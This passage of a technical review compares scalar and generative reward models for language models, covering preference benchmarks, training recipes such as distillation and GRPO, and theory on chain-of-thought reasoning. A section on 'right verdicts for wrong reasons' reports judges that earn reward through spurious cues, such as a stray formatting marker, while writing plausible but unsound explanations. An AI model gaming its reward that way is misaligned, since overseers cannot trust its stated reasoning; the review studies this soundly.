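# Scalar and generative reward models: when reasoning before judging improves preference prediction

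## Two kinds of reward model and how they are tested

A reward model scores or ranks the answers a language model gives to a prompt. Its output replaces a judgment that would otherwise have to come from people or from a trusted check of correctness, such as an answer key. The classic kind returns one number per answer. A newer kind is itself a language model that generates text. It gives its judgment in words and can write out its reasoning first. Several papers since 2024 have examined whether writing out the reasoning makes the judgment more accurate, and on which kinds of question.

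Reward models have three main uses. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy (the language model under training) so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. The second use is best-of-N sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy produces N answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the third use, data filtering, in which developers sample many answers, rank them with a reward model and keep the best for further training.

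### One question, two answers, three models

One example from Malik and colleagues' benchmark is a geometry problem about classifying a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. Answer A works through the angles and correctly classifies the triangle as acute and scalene. Answer B classifies it as obtuse, based on the false claim that 80° is more than 90°.

A scalar reward model (also called a discriminative reward model or sequence classifier) starts life as an ordinary language model. Its builders then remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in a linear layer that outputs one number, or they add such a layer on top, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, explain. The model processes the question with answer A and returns, say, 1.2. It processes the question with answer B and returns 0.4. (These scores are invented for illustration.) The Bradley–Terry model,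 a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability that A is the preferred answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A's score is 0.8 higher than B's, so the model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%, of being the answer people would choose. The Bradley–Terry loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. The loss is about 0.37 if the labeller chose A and about 1.17 if the labeller chose B, in which case the weights move further to correct the error. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both would change nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

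A direct judge is a generative reward model, meaning that it gives its judgment as text, and it does so immediately. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes a version whose prompt contains the problem, one candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of "Yes" is the score. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.80 after answer A and 0.55 after answer B, both verdicts are "Yes", but A ranks higher.

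A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before it decides. Given answer B, it might write that the largest angle is 80°, that 80° is less than 90°, and that the triangle is therefore acute. It then answers the Yes/No question, and the probability of "Yes" depends on this reasoning as well as on the problem and the answer. The model needs additional training to write useful reasoning. Its score can also vary by chance, because a second run may produce different reasoning.

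Zhang and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix for $10 a month, plus a bundle of two other services that cost $10 each, less 20%. The bundle costs $16, so he saves $34. The candidate solution overlooks the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and arrives at savings of $42. Their scalar model gave this wrong solution a correctness score of 0.999. Their reasoning judge recomputed the bundle price, found the error and gave the solution 0.0015. The gap was smaller in a second example, from a harder competition-maths set, where the scalar model gave a solution with an algebra slip 0.827 and the reasoning judge gave it 0.438. The researchers chose both examples, which show how the mechanism can work but do not show how often it does. They also trained their scalar model to classify single solutions as correct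 or incorrect, with a cross-entropy loss, rather than on Bradley–Terry pairs like the model described above.

The usual way to reduce the effect of chance is majority voting, which samples several reasoned verdicts from the same judge and takes the most common. Zhang and colleagues also call their method majority voting, but they average the probability of "Yes" over all the samples, 32 by default. The two methods can disagree. If three samples give "Yes" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, a vote count favors "Yes" two to one, while the average of 0.43 favors "No". Averaging keeps the judge's degree of confidence, so it gives a finer-grained score for ranking than a count of three votes.

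### One answer at a time, or two side by side

All the models so far judge pointwise, which means they score each answer separately and the scores are compared afterwards. A pairwise judge receives both answers in one prompt and picks between them. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a pairwise judge that writes a rationale covering both answers and then fills in a field named "better_answer".

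Scalar reward models can be pointwise, scoring each answer separately, or pairwise, taking in both answers and returning a single number for the comparison. Ye and colleagues trained one of each. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.2 percentage points on each of the test sets for text creation, maths and code, so seeing the answers side by side brought no visible gain for scalar models on those data.

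In pairwise judging, the order of the answers can sway the verdict. Position swapping addresses this by running the judge a second time with the answers exchanged. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) counts a judge as right only if the two runs together favour the right answer, so a judge passes with one correct verdict and one tie but fails if its two verdicts contradict each other.

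The rule is sensible, but it lowers the score a judge can get by guessing. A judge that flips a coin in each run gets both right only a quarter of the time, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. A pointwise scalar model scores each answer separately, so order doesn't affect it, and random scores would give it 50%. Tan and colleagues use 50% as the random baseline for everything they test. They therefore place several judges with accuracies between 34% and 41% below chance, although these judges score above the 25% expected from coin-flipping.

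Pairwise judging also requires many more judgments when there are many candidates. Comparing every pair among 32 answers takes 496 comparisons, while pointwise judging takes 32 scores. A pointwise judge can instead write a mark out of ten for each answer, but when Malik and colleagues tried this, judges often gave several answers the same mark. The researchers split the credit between tied answers.

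### Two contrasts that often run together

Whether a reward model is scalar or generative is a separate question from whether it writes reasoning before judging. The direct judge, for example, is generative but writes no reasoning. Papers often report the two comparisons as one result.

The direct judge computes its score much as the scalar model does. Both make one pass over the text and reduce the result to one number. If only "Yes" and "No" have non-negligible probability, the probability of "Yes" is the logistic function of the difference between the two tokens' raw scores, the same function used in the Bradley–Terry formula. However, the direct judge keeps its final layer from pre-training, while a scalar model typically starts with a new one with random weights.

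A reward model can also combine reasoning with a scalar head. Malik and colleagues point to models that write a critique and then produce a score through a classification head.

Even when a scalar model and a reasoning judge share a base model and training data, they differ in both reasoning and output format. If the reasoning judge wins, the reasoning or the text format may be responsible. Testing a direct judge, which gives its verdict as text without reasoning first, separates the two effects if it is trained on the same data. Published leaderboards rarely allow this separation, since their entries also differ in size, data and base model.

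Those leaderboards also include models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists them alongside scalar and generative reward models. The policy's probabilities, compared with those of the model it started from, imply a reward for any answer, which, like a scalar model's, is a number with no explanation.

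### Six benchmarks

Researchers mostly test reward models on preference benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with answers labelled better or worse. They measure accuracy, the share of items on which the model ranks the better answer above the worse one. Six general benchmarks recur in this literature, and they differ considerably in what a model must do to score well.

Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench, the oldest of these benchmarks, assembled 2,985 pairs of answers, largely from existing datasets. Many pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and the maths pairs compare a reference solution with a faulty one from a language model. A reward model could pick the better answer in some of these pairs from writing style alone.

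Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* around that objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, though the harmful answers in the safety part came from an uncensored Llama model. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing the three right versions with the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, and the hard ones pair a plainer right answer with a more elaborate wrong one. In the paper's opening example, about Schrödinger's cat, a scalar model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence on quantum superposition, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the first two scores amounts to only a 50.2% preference for the correct sentence.

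Tan and colleagues' JudgeBench also draws its pairs from a single model. They sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on difficult questions and kept the questions it answered correctly only some of the time. This makes the pairs hard to judge and, by design, hardest for GPT-4o. When they rebuilt the set with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 raised the difficulty by offering four answers, only one of them right, and by taking about 70% of its prompts from real conversations that had not appeared in earlier tests. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) spreads its prompts over 49 everyday scenarios and adds lists in which the model must rank one winner above every loser. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). One part of PPE contains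 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, and the other contains answers that a program can mark as right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Task categories (items) | Answers per item | Chance level | Who or what made the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues | Chat (358), Chat Hard (456), Safety (740), Reasoning (1,431) | 2 | 50% | Varies by subset: stronger against weaker model, existing ratings, desired against undesired refusals, sound against faulty maths and code; human verification |
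| RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues | Factuality (475), Precise Instruction Following (160), Math (183), Safety (450), Focus (495), Ties (102) | 4, one of them right; Ties has several right answers | 25%; Ties has its own scoring rule | Factuality: two language models in agreement. Instructions: checking programs. Math: majority vote, then manual check. Safety: GPT-4o with rubrics, then manual check. Focus: off-topic answers by construction. Ties: manual check |
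| RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues | Chat (129), Safety (441), Math (529), Code (228) | 6 (3 right, 3 wrong), giving 9 comparisons | 50% | Human checks; unit tests for code; reference answers for maths |
| JudgeBench, by Tan and colleagues | Knowledge (154), Reasoning (98), Math (56), Coding (42) | 2 | 50% for pointwise scores; 25% for coin flips in both orders | Automatic checkers of the source datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as a cross-check |
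| RMB, by Zhou and colleagues | 37 helpfulness and 12 harmlessness scenarios (over 18,000 pairs, plus lists) | 2, or one winner and at least 2 losers | 50% for pairs; at most 33% for lists, with random scores | GPT-4 Turbo, on a five-point scale; human comparison on a sample |
| PPE, by Frick and colleagues | Human preference (16,038 pairs); correctness in knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following (2,555 prompts) | 2 for preference; 32 for correctness, from which accuracy uses 5 right/wrong pairs | 50% | Votes of Chatbot Arena users; automatic checkers |

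The RM-Bench counts come from the statistics table in its paper and add up to 1,327. The paper's text gives 183 chat items where the table has 129, but *AdaJudge* (2026), which uses the benchmark, also reports a total of about 1,330. RewardBench has another section, made up of older preference test sets, with half the weight of each other section in the overall score.

The last column of the table matters most for preference prediction. JudgeBench, most of RM-Bench and half of PPE test whether a model can find the correct answer, on the assumption that people would prefer that answer if they could tell it was correct. The other half of PPE is the only large set of ordinary users' votes that counts toward the main scores of these six benchmarks. Such votes are noisy because people disagree. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on earlier human-preference test sets at between 60%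 and 70% for this reason, so a modest score on such data may already be near the limit.

RMB falls between the two and uses a language model's ratings as ground truth. Its labels agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of harmlessness pairs. A reward model that matched those annotators exactly would therefore be scored wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, while a judge closely related to GPT-4 might score higher because it shares GPT-4's rating tendencies.

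The six benchmarks are also not independent, so a method that suits their shared sources will score well on several of them. RM-Bench takes its code problems and some of its safety prompts from sources that RewardBench also uses, and its maths problems from a dataset that PPE also uses. PPE and JudgeBench share a source of knowledge questions.

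## How a judge is trained to reason before it decides

Preference data contain only verdicts, which are enough to train a scalar reward model or a direct judge. A reasoning judge also has to learn what to write before the verdict, and the data contain no examples of such reasoning. Researchers have addressed this in four ways. The judge can learn from its own successful reasoning or from a stronger model's. Reinforcement learning can reward correct verdicts without prescribing the reasoning. The most recent approach includes the reasoning in the Bradley–Terry formula. Most published systems combine two of these methods.

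### Learning from its own correct verdicts

The simplest method is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which was first used to train language models on questions with known answers. To train a judge this way, researchers have it sample one or more chains of reasoning for each labelled pair, each ending in a verdict. A script discards every chain whose verdict doesn't match the label. The researchers then fine-tune the judge on the remaining chains, which makes it more likely to produce similar text, and repeat the process with the improved judge.

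In the triangle problem from the previous section, a chain that compares 80° with 90° and then prefers answer A passes the filter. A chain that prefers A because it looks more carefully written would also pass, since the script checks only the verdict.

The filter also removes every pair on which the judge always fails, and these are the pairs it could learn most from. STaR addresses this by showing the model the correct answer and prompting it for reasoning that leads there. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) uses failures another way, by training on the wrong chains directly. It matches a chain that reached the correct verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict on the same item, then applies DPO, which raises the probability of the successful chain relative to the failed one.

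### Copying a stronger model

Distillation trains a judge on reasoning written by a more capable model. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set aside just under 9,000 labelled pairs, about 12% of their training data, and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge them in writing. About a quarter of Claude's judgments were wrong, mostly on the harder chat prompts. The researchers gave each of these to OpenAI's o3 with the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a corrected version with reasons for that verdict. They then trained a Qwen-2.5 model from Alibaba to reproduce Claude's correct judgments and o3's corrections word for word.

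For *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, judge each pair in a human-labelled dataset ten times, and kept the longest chain of reasoning that ended in the correct verdict. This left about 6,000 pairs for training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they repeated the training with the shortest correct chain for each pair, accuracy was lower on every benchmark, although the judgments took less compute to produce.

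Both teams followed imitation with reinforcement learning. After imitation alone, Hong and colleagues' judge scored 74.9% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, slightly below the 75.6% of a scalar model trained on the same pairs. Chen and colleagues give a short proof of why imitation might fall short. Suppose a judge could rely on a sound feature, such as whether an answer is correct, or on a trivial one, such as its length. If the two conflict mainly in cases that end in a wrong verdict, then a filter that keeps only correct verdicts also removes most of the conflicts, and the student sees few examples that could teach it to tell the features apart. Reinforcement learning lets the judge make those mistakes and lowers the probability of repeating them. The proof assumes that relying on the trivial feature tends to produce wrong verdicts, which is not always true of preference data.

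### Rewarding the correct verdict

In this recipe, the judge is the policy being trained. It writes a judgment, and a script sets the reward by comparing the verdict with the label. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several judgments of the same pair and compares their rewards. RM-R1 samples seven, and each earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. If five are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each correct judgment receives +0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training then makes the correct judgments more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Every token in a judgment receives the same credit, even if it is part of a digression.

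RM-R1 and Think-RM both use this method after their imitation stage. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips imitation because it starts from models that already write long chains of reasoning. DeepSeek-GRM, introduced in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), starts with a filter much like STaR's.

| System | Model before reinforcement learning | Input and output | Reward | How verdicts are combined |
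|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-Instruct after distillation, or a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Two answers; names the better one | +1 if correct, −1 if not | Single verdict |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Two answers; names the better one, no ties | +1 if correct, −1 if not | Knockout tournament or Elo ratings, with optional majority voting |
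| Think-RM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after imitating QwQ-32B | Two answers; names the better one or grades the preference from −3 to 3 | 1 if correct, 0 if not; 0.5 for a grade in the right direction | Sum of pairwise differences, when it trains a policy |
| DeepSeek-GRM | A model fine-tuned on its own filtered judgments | One or more answers; a numerical mark for each | +1 if the marks fit the label, −1 if not | Sum of marks over repeated samples, with an optional filter for poor samples |

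Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 has practically no effect, because GRPO's standardization gives the same result for both. The systems differ more in what they have the judge write.

RM-R1's main prompt instructs the judge to sort each question into one of two types. "Reasoning" covers maths, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference. The judge first solves these questions itself, then checks both answers against its solution. "Chat" covers open conversation, factual questions, rewriting and safety. For these, the judge lists criteria, gives each a percentage weight, justifies the weights, and compares the answers on each criterion. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. The versions built on DeepSeek-R1's distilled models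 receive a plain request to judge, without these steps.

Chen and colleagues added the parts of their recipe one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured accuracy on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8%. Reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy to 89.5%, adding written criteria raised it to 90.1%, dividing questions into two types raised it to 90.8%, and adding distillation before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, yet it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. They also report that distillation helps on every kind of task, but in their results accuracy on the Reasoning category fell from 96.3% to 95.2% at that step. The gain from distillation came mostly from ordinary chat, where accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.3%. Distillation may matter more for stability, since a 14-billion-parameter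 model trained without it wrote longer and longer judgments, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

These figures do not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the extra training. Another of their experiments comes closer. They fine-tuned one model on the verdicts alone for the 9,000 distillation pairs and another on the same verdicts preceded by reasoning, without reinforcement learning for either. The reasoning judge gained 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. But Claude and o3 wrote the reasoning it trained on, so part of the gain may come from their knowledge.

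*Reward Reasoning Model* compares a reasoning judge, trained without such teachers' notes, with a direct judge trained on the same data and base models. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored higher on RewardBench's Reasoning category (98.3% to 90.9%) but lower on Chat Hard (81.1% to 85.1%), and the overall difference was under one point. Although the reward depended only on the verdict, training also changed how the reasoning judge wrote. It used self-checking words such as "wait" in 63% of its judgments, compared with 53% for the base model, and broke the problem into parts half as often as the base model did.

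A pairwise judge needs a further procedure when there are more than two candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* describes a knockout tournament that pairs the answers at random and sends each winner to the next round, so 32 answers take 31 comparisons. Elo ratings, the system used in chess, give every answer a score based on all 496 possible comparisons or a sample of them. On competition maths problems with eight candidates each, the 32-billion-parameter judge was only slightly more accurate with Elo ratings (90.3%) than with a tournament (90.0%).

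Think-RM's aggregation rests on a more debatable assumption, that long reasoning often means the choice was close. When the judge names a winner without rating how strong the preference is, Hong and colleagues divide the verdict by the length of the reasoning, so a win after 500 tokens counts twice as much as a win after 1,000.

Reinforcement learning improved Think-RM's accuracy most on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where it rose from 74.9% to 81.5% and the average judgment became about a quarter shorter. On RM-Bench, the average length fell from 3,229 tokens to 1,799, but accuracy did not improve (75.2% before, 75.1% after), although Hong and colleagues write that the final model substantially outperforms the imitation-only version there. The whole gain over the scalar baseline's 68.3% on that benchmark came from learning from long reasoning chains.

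DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for the question at hand, then critiques the answers and gives each a mark. Scores collected by Chen and colleagues suggest that adding reinforcement learning to the filtered fine-tuning raised the 27-billion-parameter version from 84.5% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 67.0% to 69.0% on RMB. Its developers put more emphasis on repeated sampling. They add up the marks from many runs, and a small scalar model can first filter out the poor ones. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists DeepSeek-GRM at 63.6% with 32 samples, and 65.0% with the filter added, on three sets of knowledge, maths and science questions from PPE. The 32-billion-parameter judge from that paper reached 80.7% with a single sample per pair, but its training data included about 180,000 pairs built from questions with checkable answers.

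### Broad and deep reasoning

RM-R1's prompt is based on the assumption that chat questions need a list of criteria and reasoning questions need a worked solution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, tested this by training separate judges on broad and deep styles of reasoning. They first had a language model break ordinary judgments into units, each with a principle, an assessment and a small verdict. For the broad style, they merged the units from several independent judgments of the same pair and removed duplicates. For the deep style, they had the model solve the problem, then use the solution to rewrite its assessment on at most three principles. They also trained a mixed judge on broad examples for preference questions and deep examples for questions with a correct answer. All the judges started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the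 baseline on ordinary, unstructured judgments.

| Reasoning style | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

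After fine-tuning, each style helped on the kind of question it suited and hurt on the other kind. Two examples suggest why. When a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, one of the two answers was in English. The broad judge included language among its criteria and chose the Japanese answer, while the deep judge concentrated on the historical content and missed the language mismatch. In a chemistry question about which reaction would occur, the longer answer included the false claim that magnesium displaces potassium. The broad judge gave that answer credit for covering every option, but the deep judge rejected it after first working out the reaction.

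After reinforcement learning, the deep judge caught up with the broad one on preference questions and stayed 6.2 points ahead on correctness. *Beyond Length Scaling* claims that the best reasoning style depends on the task, but by these results that holds only for judges trained by imitation alone. For judges trained further, the evidence for broad reasoning is that the mixed judge beat the deep one by 1.6 points on preference questions and 1.0 on correctness.

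Reinforcement learning also taught the mixed judge to choose between the styles. It used the intended style on 73% of test items after fine-tuning and on 95% after reinforcement learning, although style wasn't part of the reward. Length doesn't explain the results, since the deep judge wrote about 700 tokens per judgment and the broad one about 820.

### Reasoning inside the Bradley–Terry formula

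A reward for correct verdicts treats a human preference like the answer to a maths problem. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, argue that this discards what made scalar models reliable, namely a statistical model of how people choose. Their judge is pointwise. It writes its reasoning o about an answer and then receives the question "Is this response good?". The probability of "Yes" depends on what it happened to write, so the answer's real score is an average over all the reasoning the judge might have produced:

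p(A) = average over o of P("Yes" | A, o)

P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If we set r(A) = log p(A), this is the Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section with an average added. The reasoning is a latent variable, which means it affects the outcome but never appears in the data.

If people chose A, the Bradley–Terry loss becomes −log p(A) + log(p(A) + p(B)). A common shortcut for latent variables replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger. That would give a safe bound for one of the two terms, but the other has the opposite sign, so the bound fails for the loss as a whole. Feng and colleagues therefore work with the gradient, written ∇, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises a quantity fastest:

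∇loss = −w × (∇log p(A) − ∇log p(B)), where w = p(B) / (p(A) + p(B))

The factor w is the probability the judge currently gives to the wrong answer. It is close to zero on pairs the judge has already learned and close to one on pairs it gets badly wrong. (The preprint's formula for estimating w has the preferred answer's probability on top, which contradicts its own derivation.) The remaining step is to estimate ∇log p(A) from a few samples of reasoning o₁, o₂ and so on:

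∇log p(A) ≈ Σ vᵢ × (∇log P("Yes" | A, oᵢ) + ∇log P(oᵢ | A)), where vᵢ = P("Yes" | A, oᵢ) / Σⱼ P("Yes" | A, oⱼ)

The first term in the brackets trains the final score and the second trains the reasoning. Suppose four samples for answer A give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and four samples for B give 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.50 and 0.25, so the judge prefers A with probability two thirds, and w is one third. The reasoning behind A's 0.9 receives 45% of the upward push on A, and the reasoning behind B's 0.4 receives 40% of the downward push on B. In practice the researchers pass these weights to GRPO as rewards when they update the reasoning.

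Feng and colleagues say earlier methods lack w and give every pair the same weight. This is not quite true of GRPO, whose updates are largest when the sampled verdicts split evenly and vanish when they all agree. GRPO therefore doesn't update on pairs the judge gets wrong every time, while Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization gives them nearly its largest weight.

Starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored 70.5% on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, 61.4% on instruction following and 81.6% on maths, compared with 69.2%, 58.7% and 77.2% for a scalar model with the same base. Without w, its scores fell to 59.1%, 58.5% and 62.1%, well below the scalar model's on the first and third sets. Giving the scalar model reasoning written by the untrained Llama changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point on each set, so reasoning text made little difference until the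 model writing it was trained.

The paper also claims that standard reinforcement learning on preference data can harm generalization. In its tests, judges trained with GRPO did substantially worse than scalar models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a pairwise GRPO judge scored 64.7%, 52.2% and 53.7% on the three sets, against 70.4%, 61.4% and 85.4% for the new method. The published RM-R1 model of the same size did no better overall, even though its training included distillation.

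On this evidence, small judges without a warm-up may well be better off with the Bradley–Terry objective, but showing that verdict rewards fail in general would require tests on larger models and on data from other sources. The test pairs come mostly from the same sources as the training pairs, so the experiments don't measure performance on unfamiliar kinds of data. The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and each judge made one attempt without voting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning alone raised a 32-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy by 3.7 points, and larger models gained more from their full training. Some of the figures also look odd. RM-R1, a further-trained version of RM-R1, and the GRPO judge all score exactly 52.2% on instruction following, and RM-R1's 55.0% on maths is far below the 67.0% that the 7-billion-parameter version achieved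 on RM-Bench's maths problems.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning because the judge has only two answers to choose between. A judge that guessed at random would match half of all labels. With ten attempts per pair, as in Think-RM's selection of examples, it would match the label at least once on about 99.9% of pairs. Reinforcement learning averages out some of this luck over many examples, but it cannot remove bad reasoning that regularly leads to the right verdict.

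The sickle-cell question shows how this can happen even in an example chosen to display good reasoning. One answer was a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other was a shorter list with explanations. RM-R1 preferred the explained list, in agreement with the label, partly because the bare list included "vision loss", which its reasoning treated as untypical of the disease. Vision loss is a known complication, because sickled cells can block the blood vessels of the retina. Chen and colleagues present the judgment as one that correctly identifies inaccuracies, and it would have earned the full reward in training.

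A judge can be consistently rewarded for bad reasoning if its training data is flawed. While preparing their training set, Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a widely used preference collection, mostly maths and code, the rejected answers contained a stray formatting marker and the accepted ones did not. A judge could have got a perfect score on those pairs by looking for the marker and writing any plausible explanation around it. The researchers removed them. Their proof in favour of reinforcement learning would not have applied to those pairs, because the marker, though trivial, leads to correct verdicts.

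A judge can also reach a verdict that doesn't follow from its reasoning. *Reward Reasoning Model* presents as a success a judgment about an ambiguous instruction that could mean either exponentiation or multiplication. The judge first decides that exponentiation is more probable and that Assistant 1 is therefore better. It then reconsiders, leans towards multiplication and names Assistant 2. The printed version omits some of the text, so the judge may have had a good reason for the change, but it would have received the same reward without one.

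Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization also doesn't check whether the reasoning is true. It favours any reasoning that raises the probability of "Yes" for the answer people chose. Feng and colleagues conclude that their judge generates informative thoughts, but their evidence is that its verdicts became more accurate. The 95% match in *Beyond Length Scaling* measures the form of the reasoning, not its soundness.

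An alternative is to train on reasons that people have written. Hong and colleagues trained a baseline judge on the annotators' own justifications from their dataset. It scored 81.0% on held-out pairs from that dataset, compared with 76.1% for a judge trained on short explanations by QwQ-32B. On RM-Bench, whose labels reflect correctness and safety rather than those annotators' tastes, the two judges scored 67.8% and 67.5%, respectively.

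## Theoretical reasons why reasoning should help or hurt

A judge can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning, so its written reasoning may contribute nothing to the verdict. There are theoretical reasons to expect the reasoning to help and others to expect it to hurt. Most of the theory is about language models in general, so each argument needs further assumptions to apply to a judge.

### More steps of computation

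Almost all current language models are transformers, which process input tokens in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another, however long the question is. Scalar models and direct judges both work within this limit. A reasoning judge can get past it because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass.

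Li, Liu and colleagues proved a version of this claim in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). Without written steps, a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that logic circuits of fixed depth can handle. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. The researchers also trained transformers on four tasks. One, modular addition, splits into parts that a model can add in parallel. The other three appear to need each result before the next step can start: composing a series of permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a logic circuit. On these three, models without written steps needed many layers or failed, while models with written steps needed only a few layers.

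The gain depends on how much the model writes. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found no concrete problem on which a number of steps proportional to log n would help. With steps proportional to n, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates its state with each symbol it reads. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A later survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), treats output length as a computational resource. This suggests that a judge gains little computing power by writing a two-sentence rationale for a long proof.

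These theorems rest on widely believed but unproven conjectures about complexity, and Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also assume an idealized form of attention. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The theorems also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a model with dozens of layers can do a short calculation in one pass. The cable-bill problem from the first section takes about four operations, so a lack of layers is unlikely to explain the scalar model's mistake.

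Checking an answer can also take fewer serial steps than producing it. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding such a route is hard in general. To check one, a model only has to confirm that every link exists and that no point repeats, and it can make these checks in parallel. A scalar model with one billion parameters ranked the valid route above the invalid one in 98.0% of test pairs without writing out any reasoning.

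A worked solution already contains the intermediate results, so a judge could check each line against the previous one in parallel. The argument that reasoning helps by adding serial computation is therefore strongest when the answer omits the work, as with only a final number or a program whose output depends on many steps of execution.

### The text format on its own

Razin and colleagues mainly compare scalar models with implicit reward models, the kind that DPO produces. Their appendices also cover direct judges, which they call "explicit generative reward models".

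Their analysis holds all layers but the last fixed and asks how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of an unseen answer. In a scalar model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where h is the list of numbers the model computes to represent a prompt and answer. The new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's, even if it shares no words with either. The direct judge's score also depends mainly on these representations, while the implicit reward depends on the exact tokens. In a test with paraphrased answers, scalar models and direct judges ranked every pair correctly, and implicit reward models got about 2% right.

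This makes it less likely that a large gain by a reasoning judge would come from replacing a numerical head with a "Yes" token. It doesn't show that the two formats are equally accurate, because the paper's claims are about how each compares with implicit rewards. A footnote allows the direct judge's input to include reasoning, but the derivation takes that text as given, so it doesn't show what writing the reasoning contributes.

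### Easier steps, and errors that carry forward

Reasoning can also help by breaking an unfamiliar question into familiar ones, an explanation that does not depend on the number of layers. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) models reasoning as a series of smaller questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers. Suppose a model has learned single-digit multiplication, multiplication by ten and addition, but has never seen 7 × 26. It can work out 7 × 2 = 14, then 10 × 14 = 140, then 7 × 6 = 42, and then 140 + 42 = 182. But if it wrongly takes 7 × 2 to be 15, multiplying by ten turns the error of 1 into an error of 10, and it ends with 192.

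The paper splits the expected error after reasoning into a benefit term and a cost term:

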